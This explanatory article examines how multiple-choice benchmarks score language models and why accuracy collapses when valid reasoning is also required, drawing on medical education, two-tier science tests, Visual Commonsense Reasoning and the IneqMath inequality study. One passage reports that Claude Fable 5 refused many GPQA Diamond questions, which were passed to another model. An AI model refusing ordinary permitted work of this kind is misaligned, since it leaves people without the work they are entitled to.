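# Why multiple-choice accuracy can collapse when answers must come with valid reasoning, and what that says about benchmark design

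## How multiple-choice benchmarks score language models

A language model is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers measure how well a model handles subjects such as science, law or medicine by testing it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, each with a short list of possible answers, usually only one of which is correct.

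### One question, from prompt to score

Here is an invented question of the usual kind.

> A rigid, sealed tank holds an ideal gas at 27 °C. A heater warms the gas until its pressure has doubled. What is the temperature of the gas now?
>
> A) 13.5 °C
> B) 54 °C
> C) 327 °C
> D) 600 °C

The four listed answers are the options. C is correct because the pressure of an ideal gas at constant volume is proportional to its absolute temperature, so doubling the pressure takes the gas from 300 kelvin to 600 kelvin, which is 327 °C. The other three options are distractors, which a careful question writer picks to catch particular mistakes. Someone who halves instead of doubling chooses A, someone who doubles the Celsius figure chooses B, and someone who forgets to convert back from kelvin chooses D.

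The model receives all this as a single text, with an instruction at the top. Testers word the instruction differently. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, tells the model to answer the question and finish with a line such as "Answer: A", according to its published rules, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The model then writes a response, which may be only the answer line, but today models usually write out their working first, which is called chain-of-thought. For the gas question, a model would convert 27 °C to 300 kelvin, double that, convert back, and end with "Answer: C". Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of working before they answer. The first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that the best score on an index combining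 many benchmarks has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

Next, the letter has to be found in each response, and with thousands of questions, a program does this. The simplest programs use regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular strings of characters. The program at Artificial Analysis first searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If that fails, it tries eight looser patterns in turn, such as "answer is C" or a lone letter at the very end. It always takes the last match, so a model that corrects itself midway is scored on its final choice.

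The program compares the letter with the answer key. A match earns one point and anything else earns zero. For a benchmark of *N* questions, where *ĉᵢ* is the letter extracted for question *i* and *aᵢ* is the letter in the key, the score is

answer accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*ĉᵢ* = *aᵢ*]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two letters agree and 0 if they do not. Nothing in this formula depends on the working. A response that derives 327 °C from the gas law earns one point, and so does a response that consists of "Answer: C" alone.

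### Chance level

A model that picks letters at random can expect to get 25% of questions right when there are four options and 10% when there are ten. This share, one divided by the number of options, is called the chance level. A score of 25% on a four-option benchmark is therefore no evidence of knowledge.

Guessing also lifts scores well above that level. If a model can work out a share *p* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score with *k* options is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. A model that can work out 60% of the questions would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Most guesses need not be blind, because some options are easy to rule out. For example, heating a gas does not cool it, so anyone can rule out option A above and guess among the other three. Options may also contain option cues, which are features that point to the correct answer without the intended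 reasoning. These cues raise the score a model can reach without solving anything.

### Free-response questions and model graders

Without its four options, the gas question becomes a free-response question, which the model must answer in its own words or symbols. Lucky guesses almost disappear, but answers become harder to mark. "600 K" is the same temperature as "327 °C", and "about 330 degrees" is arguably close enough, but a program that accepts only the exact text "327 °C" would reject both.

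Testers often use a second language model, the grader, to make this judgment. It receives the question, the response and a reference answer, and checks whether the response's answer matches the reference. Artificial Analysis uses a grader for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-vetted questions, and chose it by comparing candidate models' grades with human judgments.

The prompts for that benchmark require an explanation with each answer, but the grader is instructed to check only whether the final answer matches the reference, and not to solve the problem itself. A free-response benchmark can therefore ignore the reasoning as completely as a multiple-choice one. Researchers measure justified accuracy, the share of questions with both a correct answer and valid reasoning, by having a grader judge the reasoning too, which requires different instructions and a much harder judgment.

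### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the oldest of three frequently cited multiple-choice benchmarks. It has four options per question and covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to business ethics. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, according to CodeSOTA. The highest score listed in sourc-dev's *Highest Benchmark* is 92.3%, for OpenAI's 2024 model o1. These figures are approximate because both sites collect scores rather than run the tests themselves. Many newer models have no published MMLU score.

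MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with ten options per question. It has 12,000 graduate-level questions in 14 subject areas, according to Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 92.38%, on *MMLU Pro*, a results page run by Vals AI, another independent tester.

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") contains 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs score 65%, while skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access. Developers usually quote results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both consulted experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* in autumn 2026, at 96.3%.

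Scores this high leave little room to tell models apart, a condition known as saturation. The comparison table in OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists six models from three companies with scores between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. The benchmark has 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point, so about seven questions separate the highest score from the lowest. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives one of the six, Claude Fable 5, a score of 93.18%, plus or minus 1.94 points, a range that covers most of the spread among the six models.

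As a result, testers are relying less on multiple-choice benchmarks. Vals AI no longer runs MMLU-Pro on new models. According to R&D World, Anthropic plans to stop reporting GPQA Diamond scores. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its combined index in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September, and it lists none of the index's nine current evaluations as multiple-choice. It still runs GPQA Diamond on new models and publishes those results separately.

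### Why the format is popular

Benchmarks use multiple-choice questions partly because they are easy to mark. Once the questions and answer key exist, marking a response takes a few lines of code and no expert's time. Marking is also more objective than essay grading. *Improving Score Reliability* points out that open questions can be hard to grade even for people, who disagree about what deserves credit.

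*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) describes multiple-choice testing as common practice for mainstream models.

Scores are also comparable, because every tester can use the same questions and answer key. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, and Artificial Analysis measured 96.3%, a difference of less than one question. Epoch AI systematically compares the GPQA Diamond scores that developers report with the results of its own runs.

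### How the extraction method changes a score

Identifying the letter a model has chosen is harder than it sounds. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on eight small models, with one to eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each. The first used 18 regular expressions. The second used xFinder, a pair of language models that other researchers had trained to pick out the intended answer. The third needs no written response. The tester ends the prompt with "Answer:" and checks which letter the model rates as the most probable next piece of text. This is quick, but the model can't write out its reasoning before answering.

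Four people also read 1,000 responses and recorded the answer each one seemed to give. The researchers measured agreement with these readers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 100 for perfect agreement. The regular expressions scored 97.9 when the prompt demanded a fixed answer format and 84.3 when it asked for chain-of-thought. Agreement for the better xFinder model fell from 98.4 to 89.7.

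These disagreements change scores. On a corrected version of MMLU, with chain-of-thought, Llama-3.2-1B scored 38.8% when regular expressions extracted its answers and 44.9% when xFinder extracted them from the same responses. The gap was only 0.6 points for the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, so it depends heavily on the model and may be small for models larger than these. Requiring a strict answer format may help, but it can also lower scores. On science and mathematics questions, the models scored 2.5 points lower, as measured with xFinder, when the prompt dictated the format than when they could answer freely.

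Testers need a rule for scoring responses that contain no answer letter. Claude Fable 5 refused many GPQA Diamond questions, and Vals AI passed these to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. The combined score was 93.18%. It would have been 55.56% if every refusal had been marked wrong, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Some failures in the study by Molfese and colleagues come from answers that contradict their own reasoning, rather than from format. When asked where most Venus figurines come from, a model wrote that the majority come from Europe, then concluded with the letter for Africa. The human readers marked such responses as having no valid answer. To test xFinder on this problem, the researchers built 1,000 responses with contradictory final answers. The better xFinder model flagged 1.9% of them and returned a letter for nearly all the others.

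### What a correct letter supports

The validity of a test is the degree to which its score supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and poor for another. A result of 96% on GPQA Diamond strongly supports the claim that a model will choose the right option on similar questions. Many readers also take it to mean that the model can reason through graduate-level science. Close agreement between testers does not support this broader claim, because they all score only which option the model chose.

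Another response to the gas question earns full credit even though it relies on a false rule. The model writes that every doubling of pressure raises a gas's temperature by 300 degrees, adds 300 to 27, and answers C. The rule gives the right result here only because the gas started at 300 kelvin. For a gas that starts at 127 °C, it would give 427 °C instead of the correct 527 °C.

Language models can give correct answers with faulty explanations. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) collects several examples, including a reading comprehension study in which models that answered the main question correctly often made mistakes when explaining their answers to its subquestions. These findings don't settle how often this happens on widely used benchmarks, or how much we can infer about a model's reasoning from a correct letter.

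## Scoring the answer and the reasoning together

To find out how often a correct answer comes with faulty reasoning, testers have to check both whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning is valid, meaning that its steps are true or properly derived and together support the answer. Each study sets its own standard for valid reasoning, and that standard can change the results a great deal.

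### Three measures

Out of all questions, answer accuracy, *A*, counts every correct answer, while justified accuracy, *J*, counts only those with valid reasoning. The soundness rate, *S*, is the share of correct answers whose reasoning is valid. A single multiplication connects them:

*J* = P(correct) × P(valid reasoning given correct) = *A* × *S*

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives valid reasoning for 60 of those 80. Its answer accuracy is 80%, its justified accuracy is 60%, and its soundness rate is 60/80, or 75%.

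Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019) gave people the same kind of test in *Guessing right*. They asked 148 medical students to diagnose up to 15 simulated patients each and justify each diagnosis in writing. The students diagnosed correctly in 1,135 of 2,080 attempts, an answer accuracy of 54.6%. The researchers accepted 1,042 of the explanations behind those correct diagnoses, so justified accuracy was 50.1% and the soundness rate 92%. Of the other 93 explanations, 80 contained an error and 13 came from students who admitted guessing.

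Justified accuracy can never exceed answer accuracy, because every response that counts towards *J* also counts towards *A*. A single correct answer with faulty reasoning makes the score fall, and almost anyone who takes a long test will produce one. How far the score falls is therefore much more informative than whether it falls.

The soundness rate depends on the starting answer accuracy as well as the size of the fall. A fall of 10 points from 90% leaves a soundness rate of 89%, while the same fall from 20% leaves 50%. Low answer accuracy doesn't imply a low soundness rate, however. In the study by Braun and colleagues, between 86% and 100% of the explanations for correct diagnoses were acceptable in every case except one on heart failure, where 70% were. The researchers found no correlation between how hard a case was and how often a correct diagnosis came with a faulty explanation.

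The formula holds only within one set of responses. If testers run a benchmark normally and then again with a prompt that requires a justification, the model's answers may change. The difference between the two scores then reflects both changed answers and faulty reasoning. To separate the two effects, testers need the answer accuracy from the second run.

Justified accuracy also gives no credit for valid reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. A model that correctly derives 327 °C for the gas question in the previous section, but then writes "Answer: D" by mistake, gets no credit under either way of scoring.

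### What a test can demand as a reason

The least demanding way to test reasoning is to have people choose a reason from a list. For the gas question, the list might include "at constant volume, pressure is proportional to absolute temperature" and "at constant volume, pressure is proportional to temperature in degrees Celsius". A program can mark the reason as easily as the answer. However, guessing will sometimes produce the right reason, and the list may contain option cues of its own.

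A test can instead require test takers to write their reasons, which a person or a model must then judge. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) used 20,964 responses from students who answered mathematics questions on the teaching platform Eedi and explained their answers. Expert raters labelled 60% of these as correct answers with sound reasoning.

A short written reason can be true without being enough to establish the answer. "Pressure is proportional to absolute temperature" is a good reason to expect a hotter gas, but it doesn't show that the temperature is 327 °C. A full derivation does, because it has to show the conversion to 300 kelvin, the doubling to 600 and the conversion back. It also gives the grader more steps to check for mistakes.

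The most demanding requirement is to justify rejecting every other option as well. *The Justification Effect on Two-Tier Multiple-Choice Exams* (Frank Bolton, Lehr and colleagues, 2024) describes an exam that asks students why the wrong answers are wrong, to learn more about what they understand. This adds little for the gas question, since a derivation of 327 °C already rules out the other three temperatures. It adds much more when several options partly fit the facts, as in a medical diagnosis, where rejecting a plausible disease requires evidence against it.

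Medical students seem to neglect evidence against a diagnosis. In *Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning reveals low performance* (Staal, Waechter and colleagues, 2023), 121 first- and second-year medical students worked through 10 or 11 simulated cases. They listed possible diagnoses and marked which findings made each one more or less likely. They marked 7.7 times as many findings as "more likely" than as "less likely", and the ratio was no different for incorrect diagnoses.

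These students averaged 7.45 out of 10 for the final diagnosis but only 3.9 for justification. The justification score is not directly comparable with the 92% soundness rate in the other medical study because the standards differ. Braun and colleagues classed an explanation as correct if it contained no false statements. Staal and colleagues gave a point for each required link between a finding and a diagnosis, and deducted half a point for each wrong one. A brief explanation without mistakes would probably pass the first standard but score badly on the second. These students were also at an earlier stage of training. Both of their averages include partial credit, so dividing one by the other does not give a soundness rate.

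The study also shows that reasoning can improve without a visible change in answers. Over the series of cases, with feedback after each one, the average justification score rose from 3.13 to 4.40, while the score for the final diagnosis did not change significantly. A test that scored only the diagnosis would have missed the improvement.

### Two-tier tests in science education

Science teachers scored answers and reasons together decades before researchers did so with language models. Treagust's *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching* traces the practice to Tamir, who proposed in 1971 that students should justify their choices. Treagust and others later turned the justification into a second multiple-choice question, which makes the test quick to mark. In these two-tier tests, students earn credit only if they choose both the correct answer and the correct reason.

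The first tier usually has two to four options, and the second usually has four reasons. Question writers take the wrong reasons from research on common misconceptions, or from students' written explanations and interviews. *Osmosis and Diffusion Conceptual Assessment* describes a two-tier biology test with 12 questions, each asking what happens in a situation and then why. The wrong options come from 20 common student misconceptions.

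One of Treagust's examples, for students aged 14 to 16, states that the compound of magnesium and oxygen can serve as a heat-resistant lining for furnaces. The student chooses true or false, then picks a reason from a list of four. The statement is true, and the correct reason is that strong ionic forces hold the magnesium and oxide ions together. A student who believes that the bonds are covalent, which is one of the wrong reasons listed, can also choose "true" and would get full credit on an ordinary true-or-false test. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed, because a random choice is right half the time on the first tier but only one time in eight on both.

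*Classroom Test of Scientific Reasoning* (Lawson, 2000) applies the format to general skills such as proportional reasoning and probability. In *Insights from coherence in students' scientific reasoning skills*, Bhaw, Kriek and Lemmer (2023) gave the test to 71 first-year university students in South Africa. They analysed seven of its 12 pairs of questions, leaving out five that an earlier study had found unreliable.

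Bhaw and colleagues published the share of correct answers and the share of correct reasons separately, which is not enough to determine justified accuracy. On the first question, about whether flattening a ball of clay changes its weight, 66.7% of students chose the correct answer and 52.2% chose the correct reason. The share who chose both could be anywhere from 18.9% to 52.2%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

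Fortunately, the researchers also published the correlation between the tiers, which measures that overlap. If *a* is the share of correct answers, *b* the share of correct reasons and *r* the correlation between the two right-or-wrong scores, then

*J* = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

For the clay question, *r* is 0.74 and justified accuracy is 52.2%, the highest value possible, because everyone who chose the correct reason had also chosen the correct answer. The table shows results for three questions. The last two columns are calculated with this formula and rounded to whole students.

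| Question | Correct answer | Correct reason | Both correct | Soundness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a flattened clay ball | 66.7% | 52.2% | 52.2% | 78% |
| Link between size and tail colour in mice | 63.4% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 56% |
| Chance of drawing a red block | 38.0% | 71.8% | 36.6% | 96% |

About one in five students who answered the clay question correctly chose a wrong reason, as did nearly half of those who answered the mouse question correctly. The shares of correct answers with sound reasons are well below the medical students' 92%. The medical students wrote their own explanations and had no list of diagnoses to choose from. The sample is small enough that one student moves each percentage by more than a point.

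Justified accuracy is lower than answer accuracy on the red-block question too, but only by one student. Far more students chose the correct reason than the correct answer, and about 25 chose the correct reason after a wrong answer. Bhaw and colleagues suggest that students could have matched the correct reason, "3 out of 6 pieces are red", to the diagram without understanding probability. If so, choosing the correct reason from a list can require as little understanding as choosing the correct answer from one.

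Soeharto and Csapó (2021) point out in *Evaluating item difficulty patterns for assessing student misconceptions in science* that a two-tier test also can't distinguish a student who guessed from one who lacked the knowledge. Some test designers have responded by adding a third tier that asks students how confident they are. They treat a confident wrong answer as a misconception and an unconfident one as a lack of knowledge.

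### Visual Commonsense Reasoning

*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning, an early AI benchmark with the same structure. It contains 290,000 questions about still images from films, such as why one person in a restaurant is pointing at another. The model chooses one of four answers, then one of four rationales, and earns credit only if both choices are correct. Random guessing yields 25% at each stage but only 6.25% (1/4 × 1/4) on the two together.

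The benchmark's designers reused every correct answer exactly three times, as a distractor for three other questions, so that wording alone would not make any answer more likely to be correct. This largely worked. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 27.7% on answers when given only the options, barely above chance.

BERT did much better when it was also given the question, although it still had no access to the image. The designers built a model, R2C, that takes the image as input. The table shows both models' results on the test questions, along with human results. The last column is the answer score multiplied by the rationale score.

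| | Answer | Rationale | Both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| BERT, text only | 53.9% | 64.5% | 35.0% | 34.8% |
| R2C | 65.1% | 67.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Humans | 91.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% | 84.6% |

Requiring a rationale was bound to lower every score, but it lowered the models' scores much more than the human score. BERT's fell by 19 points and R2C's by 21, compared with 6 for humans. The soundness rates were 65% for BERT, 68% for R2C and 93% for humans.

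For the rationale column, the model receives the question together with the correct answer, even if it would have chosen a different one. The rationale score therefore measures how well a model can find support for the correct answer it was given. This is easier than justifying its own choice, which helps explain how BERT could do better on rationales than on answers.

The joint scores are also very close to the products, as we would expect if success at one stage were independent of success at the other. BERT found the right rationale for 64.5% of all questions and for 64.9% of those it had answered correctly. If the same understanding of a scene produced both choices, the successes should fall on the same questions, and the joint score could be as high as 53.9%. However, this is weak evidence about understanding, because the human scores show the same pattern. People made few mistakes,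 and these may have come mostly from slips or unclear questions.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) later tested more directly how the models chose rationales. In *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, they removed the question from the rationale stage and left only the correct answer. R2C's score fell from 67.2% to 66.3%, and two other models lost 0.8 and 0.1 points. A rationale is supposed to explain why an answer is right for a particular question, so a model that relied on the question should have lost much more.

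The researchers concluded that the models were mostly matching words, since the correct rationale often repeats words from the correct answer. When they replaced some words throughout the problems with synonyms, R2C's rationale score fell to 54.7%. Its answer score dropped by a similar amount, so the models were sensitive to wording in general. Current models are far more capable, and these figures don't apply to them. The design is still flawed, because any test that reveals the correct answer before asking for a reason gives a cue to the reason.

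### How much of a score can be luck

Lucky guesses are the simplest source of correct answers without valid reasoning. To estimate how many a score contains, assume as before that a model knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest, so that *A* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. The second term is the part that comes from luck. We can't observe *p*, but we can work out the lucky part from the wrong answers. Under this assumption every wrong answer is a failed guess, and each lucky guess comes with *k* − 1 failed ones on average. Wrong answers make up 1 − *A* of the total, so

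luck = (1 − *A*)/(*k* − 1)

A random guess on a four-option question is wrong three times as often as it is right. If all the wrong answers behind a 70% score were random guesses, the score includes 30/3 = 10 points of luck, and the model answered the other 60% without guessing. If a guess never comes with valid reasoning, we should expect justified accuracy of at most 60% and a soundness rate of at most 86% (60/70). With ten options, a 70% score includes only 3.3 points of luck. At 96% on four options, about where the best models now are on GPQA Diamond, luck accounts for 1.3 points.

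If a model scores 70% on answers alone and 30% when it must also give valid reasoning, blind guessing explains at most 10 of the 40 points lost. Something else must explain the remaining 30. The model may have used the options to find the answer, it may know the answer but be unable to justify it, or the grader may have rejected valid reasoning.

The estimate is an upper limit on luck as long as any guessing is random. Models also choose wrong options because of mistakes in their working, and those errors don't imply any lucky correct answers. If half the wrong answers in the 70% example came from such mistakes, only 5 points of the score would be luck.

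Partial knowledge has the opposite effect. If a model can always rule out two of the four options, it guesses between the remaining two, and each lucky guess comes with only one failed guess on average. A score of 70% would then consist of 40 points of knowledge and 30 points of luck. The same accuracy can therefore include very different amounts of guessing, because the model may be choosing among fewer options than the question lists.

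The study by Braun and colleagues allows a rough check of the know-or-guess assumption. The researchers designed each case so that three diagnoses were plausible after the patient's history, and estimated that a guess would be right about 30% of the time. With three options and an answer accuracy of 54.6%, the formula predicts 22.7 percentage points of accuracy to come from lucky guesses. Correct diagnoses with faulty or guessed explanations made up only 4.5 points. Most of the wrong diagnoses probably came from faulty reasoning rather than guessing. Some students may also have guessed correctly and then written an explanation without errors, which would be scored as valid.

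Testers can reduce guessing by offering an "unsure" option. Netere, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of Pharmacology Concept Inventory for Concept‐Based Learning*, added one to each question and then asked students to explain their choice in writing. On average, 48% of the responses from 70 students were correct, 35% were distractors and 17% were "unsure". If the students had been forced to pick an answer, some of that 17% would have been correct by luck.

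### How requirements compound

A strict test can produce a large fall even when most of a model's reasoning is good. Suppose a test asks for an explanation of all four options, one for why the correct option is right and three for why the others are wrong. If each explanation passes 90% of the time, independently of the rest, all four pass on only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or 66% of questions. With ten options, the share drops to 35%. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a full derivation. Twenty steps that are each correct 99% of the time give a flawless derivation 82% of the time, and at 95% per step the figure is 36%.

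Explanations of the same question are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misunderstands the subject will probably get several of them wrong. The share of questions that pass could range from 60%, if no two failures fell on the same question, to 90%, if all the failures fell on the same questions, so 66% is near the bottom of the range. Researchers can show where a model falls in this range by reporting how often each explanation passes as well as how often all of them do.

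Which explanations a test requires can affect the score more than which model takes it. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and each of its explanations has a 90% chance of passing. If the test asks only for an explanation of the chosen option, justified accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, a fall of 8 points. If it asks for explanations of all four options and they pass independently, justified accuracy is 0.8 × 0.656 = 52%, a fall of more than 27 points. The model has the same knowledge and explains each option equally well in both tests. Grader errors compound in the same way, because the grader may wrongly reject any additional explanation.

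Such strictness makes sense where one bad step ruins the result, as in a mathematical proof, but less sense where the correct option needs a careful argument and the distractors are obviously absurd. A fall of 27 points under one requirement and 8 points under another may reflect equally good reasoning, so the falls measured for current language models are comparable only between studies that used similar requirements.

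## Falls measured on science and mathematics questions

*Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, a study from the 2025 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used the strictest requirement described above, a justification for every option. The researchers tested 21 models from three model families on GPQA and on 500 questions about Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which they collected from public material online. Each model had to choose an option, show its reasoning and justify its verdict on every option. Every model scored 10 to 45 percentage points lower than when only the final answer counted.

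The study's abstract doesn't give scores for individual models or describe the grader or the rubric. Without the starting scores, readers can't convert the falls into soundness rates.

Even the largest of these falls could occur with fairly good explanations, because every option needs its own justification and one failed explanation loses the question. If a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and each explanation passes 81% of the time, independently of the others, the score falls by about 46 points. Blind guessing would account for at most 7 of those points. The fall can therefore be large on a well-known benchmark, but explaining it requires studies with more published detail.

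### Inequalities with six options

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides that detail for IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 inequality problems. The problems are as hard as those in mathematical Olympiads, contests for the strongest school students. Medallists at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote new problems for the test to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training, and a separate group of experts reviewed the problems.

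The researchers wanted problems that call for a proof but have an answer that is easy to check. In 104 of them, the model sees two expressions with a gap in between and chooses the relation that always holds. The six options are ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above". The other 96 are free-response questions that ask for a constant, such as the largest *C* for which *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) holds for all positive *a* and *b*. (The answer is 2.)

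The prompt asked for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". Five graders, all of them language models, then checked each response. One compared the final answer with the reference. The other four each looked for a particular flaw:

- drawing a general conclusion from a few examples
- skipping a step that needs justification
- using rounded numbers where the argument needs exact ones
- making an arithmetic mistake

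Justified accuracy, which the researchers call overall accuracy, is the share of responses that passed all five checks. Both scores come from the same responses, so changed answers can't explain the fall.

Across the 24 models in the main results, answer accuracy on the relation questions averaged 39.0% and justified accuracy averaged 5.5%. Blind guessing among six options could account for at most 12 of the 33.5 points lost. The table shows some individual results, with soundness rates calculated from the two scores.

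| Model | Answer accuracy | Justified accuracy | Fall in points | Soundness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 70.2% | 7.7% | 62.5 | 11% |
| o4-mini | 66.3% | 16.3% | 50.0 | 25% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.7% | 53.8 | 14% |
| o3-mini | 55.8% | 11.5% | 44.3 | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.0% | 4.8% | 44.2 | 10% |
| o3 | 43.3% | 23.1% | 20.2 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5% | 1.9% | 35.6 | 5% |
| Average of 24 models | 39.0% | 5.5% | 33.5 | 14% |

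The models rank very differently on the two scores. xAI's Grok 3 mini had the most correct answers, 73 out of 104, but only 8 of them came with reasoning that passed. OpenAI's o3 had 45 correct answers, 24 of them with reasoning that passed. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

On the free-response questions, average answer accuracy was 47.4% and justified accuracy was 4.5%. This fall of 42.9 points is even larger than the one on the multiple-choice questions, so the answer options are not the main reason accuracy falls. Models evidently could find a correct constant without proving it, just as they could find a correct relation.

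### A correct option from a few test values

One of the examples that Sheng and colleagues published shows how this can happen. The question asks which relation always holds between two expressions, for positive *a*, *b* and *c*:

> (*a* + √(*ab*) + ∛(*abc*)) / 3  ∛(*a* × (*a* + *b*)/2 × (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3)

GPT-4.1 began by setting all three variables to 1, which makes both sides equal to 1. It then tried *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = 16, which makes the left side 7/3, or about 2.33, and the right side the cube root of 17.5, or about 2.60. After a few more tests in which the left side was smaller, it chose "≤", which is correct.

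The two calculations leave only "≤" and "none of the above". The first rules out "<" and ">", because the sides can be equal. The second rules out "=" and "≥", because the left side can be smaller. Testing more values can make "≤" look more likely, but it can't rule out that the left side is larger for some values the model hasn't tried.

A simpler comparison, between 2ˣ and *x*² for positive *x*, shows why this matters. The correct option is "none of the above", because 2ˣ is larger at *x* = 1 (2 against 1) but smaller at *x* = 3 (8 against 9). Testing only *x* = 1, 2, 4 and 5 would suggest "≥", because the two are equal at *x* = 2 (both 4) and *x* = 4 (both 16), and 2ˣ is larger again at *x* = 5 (32 against 25).

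A proof has to cover all positive values at once. The reference solution for the question above uses the AM-GM inequality, which states that the average of several positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean. (For three numbers, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product.) Let *R* be the right-hand expression. By AM-GM, √(*ab*) is at most (*a* + *b*)/2, so √(*ab*) is also at most ∛(*ab*(*a* + *b*)/2). Using this bound for the middle term and applying AM-GM three more times gives

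*a*/*R* ≤ (1 + 2*a*/(*a* + *b*) + 3*a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*)) / 3

√(*ab*)/*R* ≤ (1 + 1 + 3*b*/(*a* + *b* + *c*)) / 3

∛(*abc*)/*R* ≤ (1 + 2*b*/(*a* + *b*) + 3*c*/(*a* + *b* + *c*)) / 3

When we add the three lines, the fractions on the right combine into whole numbers, giving a total of (4 + 2 + 3)/3 = 3. So *a* + √(*ab*) + ∛(*abc*) is at most 3*R*, and dividing by 3 gives the result. GPT-4.1's response contains nothing like this argument, but it earns the same point for answer accuracy as a full proof would.

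Testing values can also lead to a wrong option when the model makes an arithmetic error. On another relation question, GPT-4o mini tried *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2. The left side is then 9/16, which is more than the 1/3 on the right, but the model calculated 5/16, which is less. It concluded that neither side was always larger and chose "none of the above", although the correct answer was "≥".

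### Where the reasoning failed

Skipped steps were the most common flaw. The table shows how often the average model failed each check. The percentages cover all responses, including those with wrong answers, and one response can fail several checks.

| Flaw | All 200 problems | Relation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped or unjustified step | 85.0% | 81.3% |
| General conclusion from examples | 59.7% | 54.5% |
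| Improper rounding | 26.9% | 31.2% |
| Arithmetic mistake | 6.8% | 7.2% |

A skipped step may still be true. On one free-response problem, o4-mini had to maximize *abc* + *bcd* + *cde* + *dea* + *eab* for five positive numbers that add up to 5. It argued that, by symmetry, the maximum must occur when all five are equal, which gives the correct answer of 5. The claim is true for this expression, but symmetry doesn't guarantee it. The expression *x*² + *y*² is also symmetric, but if *x* + *y* = 2, it is smallest when *x* and *y* are equal.

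Other responses failed despite containing most of a proof. For a question about the sides of a triangle, GPT-4o chose a suitable substitution and the right inequality, but then wrote that (1/2)³ is 1/6 instead of 1/8. Its final answer was correct, but the response gets no credit towards justified accuracy, just like one that only tests a few numbers. The average of 5.5% therefore leaves out partial progress towards a proof.

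The models also had different weaknesses. On the relation questions, GPT-4.1 drew general conclusions from examples in 81% of its responses, compared with 5% for o3. Half of o3's responses still contained a skipped or unjustified step, by far its most common flaw. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, failed the rounding check in 79% of its responses.

Some failures seem to come from not finding the right method. When several models were given the theorems needed for each of 200 practice problems, their justified accuracy rose by up to 11 points, with o3-mini gaining the most. This result needs some caution, because the solution presented as a success is invalid. In it, o4-mini shows that *a*² + *b*² + *c*² is at least 3 and *abc* is at most 1, then concludes that *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + 4*abc*/3 is at least 3 + 4/3. That doesn't follow, because an upper limit on *abc* can't support a lower limit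 on the sum.

### The 10,000-token limit

By default, Sheng and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens of output per problem, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 5.8% of the relation questions correctly, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. It probably ran out of tokens before answering most problems.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show how such a limit can hide a fall. Over all 200 problems, its answer accuracy was 7.0% and its justified accuracy was 6.0%. The one-point fall and the soundness rate of 86% mostly reflect how few problems the model finished, rather than excellent reasoning. Unfinished responses also contain less for graders to fault, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the rounding check on every problem. The average failure rates above therefore probably understate how often completed solutions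 fail.

Raising the token limit helped some models much more than others. The justified accuracy of o3 on all 200 problems rose from 21% to about 31% and then levelled off. o1 stayed at 8% whether the limit was 5,000 or 40,000 tokens. In a separate experiment on 40 randomly chosen problems, presumably with a higher limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 43%. GPT-5, which led the IneqMath leaderboard in December 2025, ran with a limit of 30,000 tokens.

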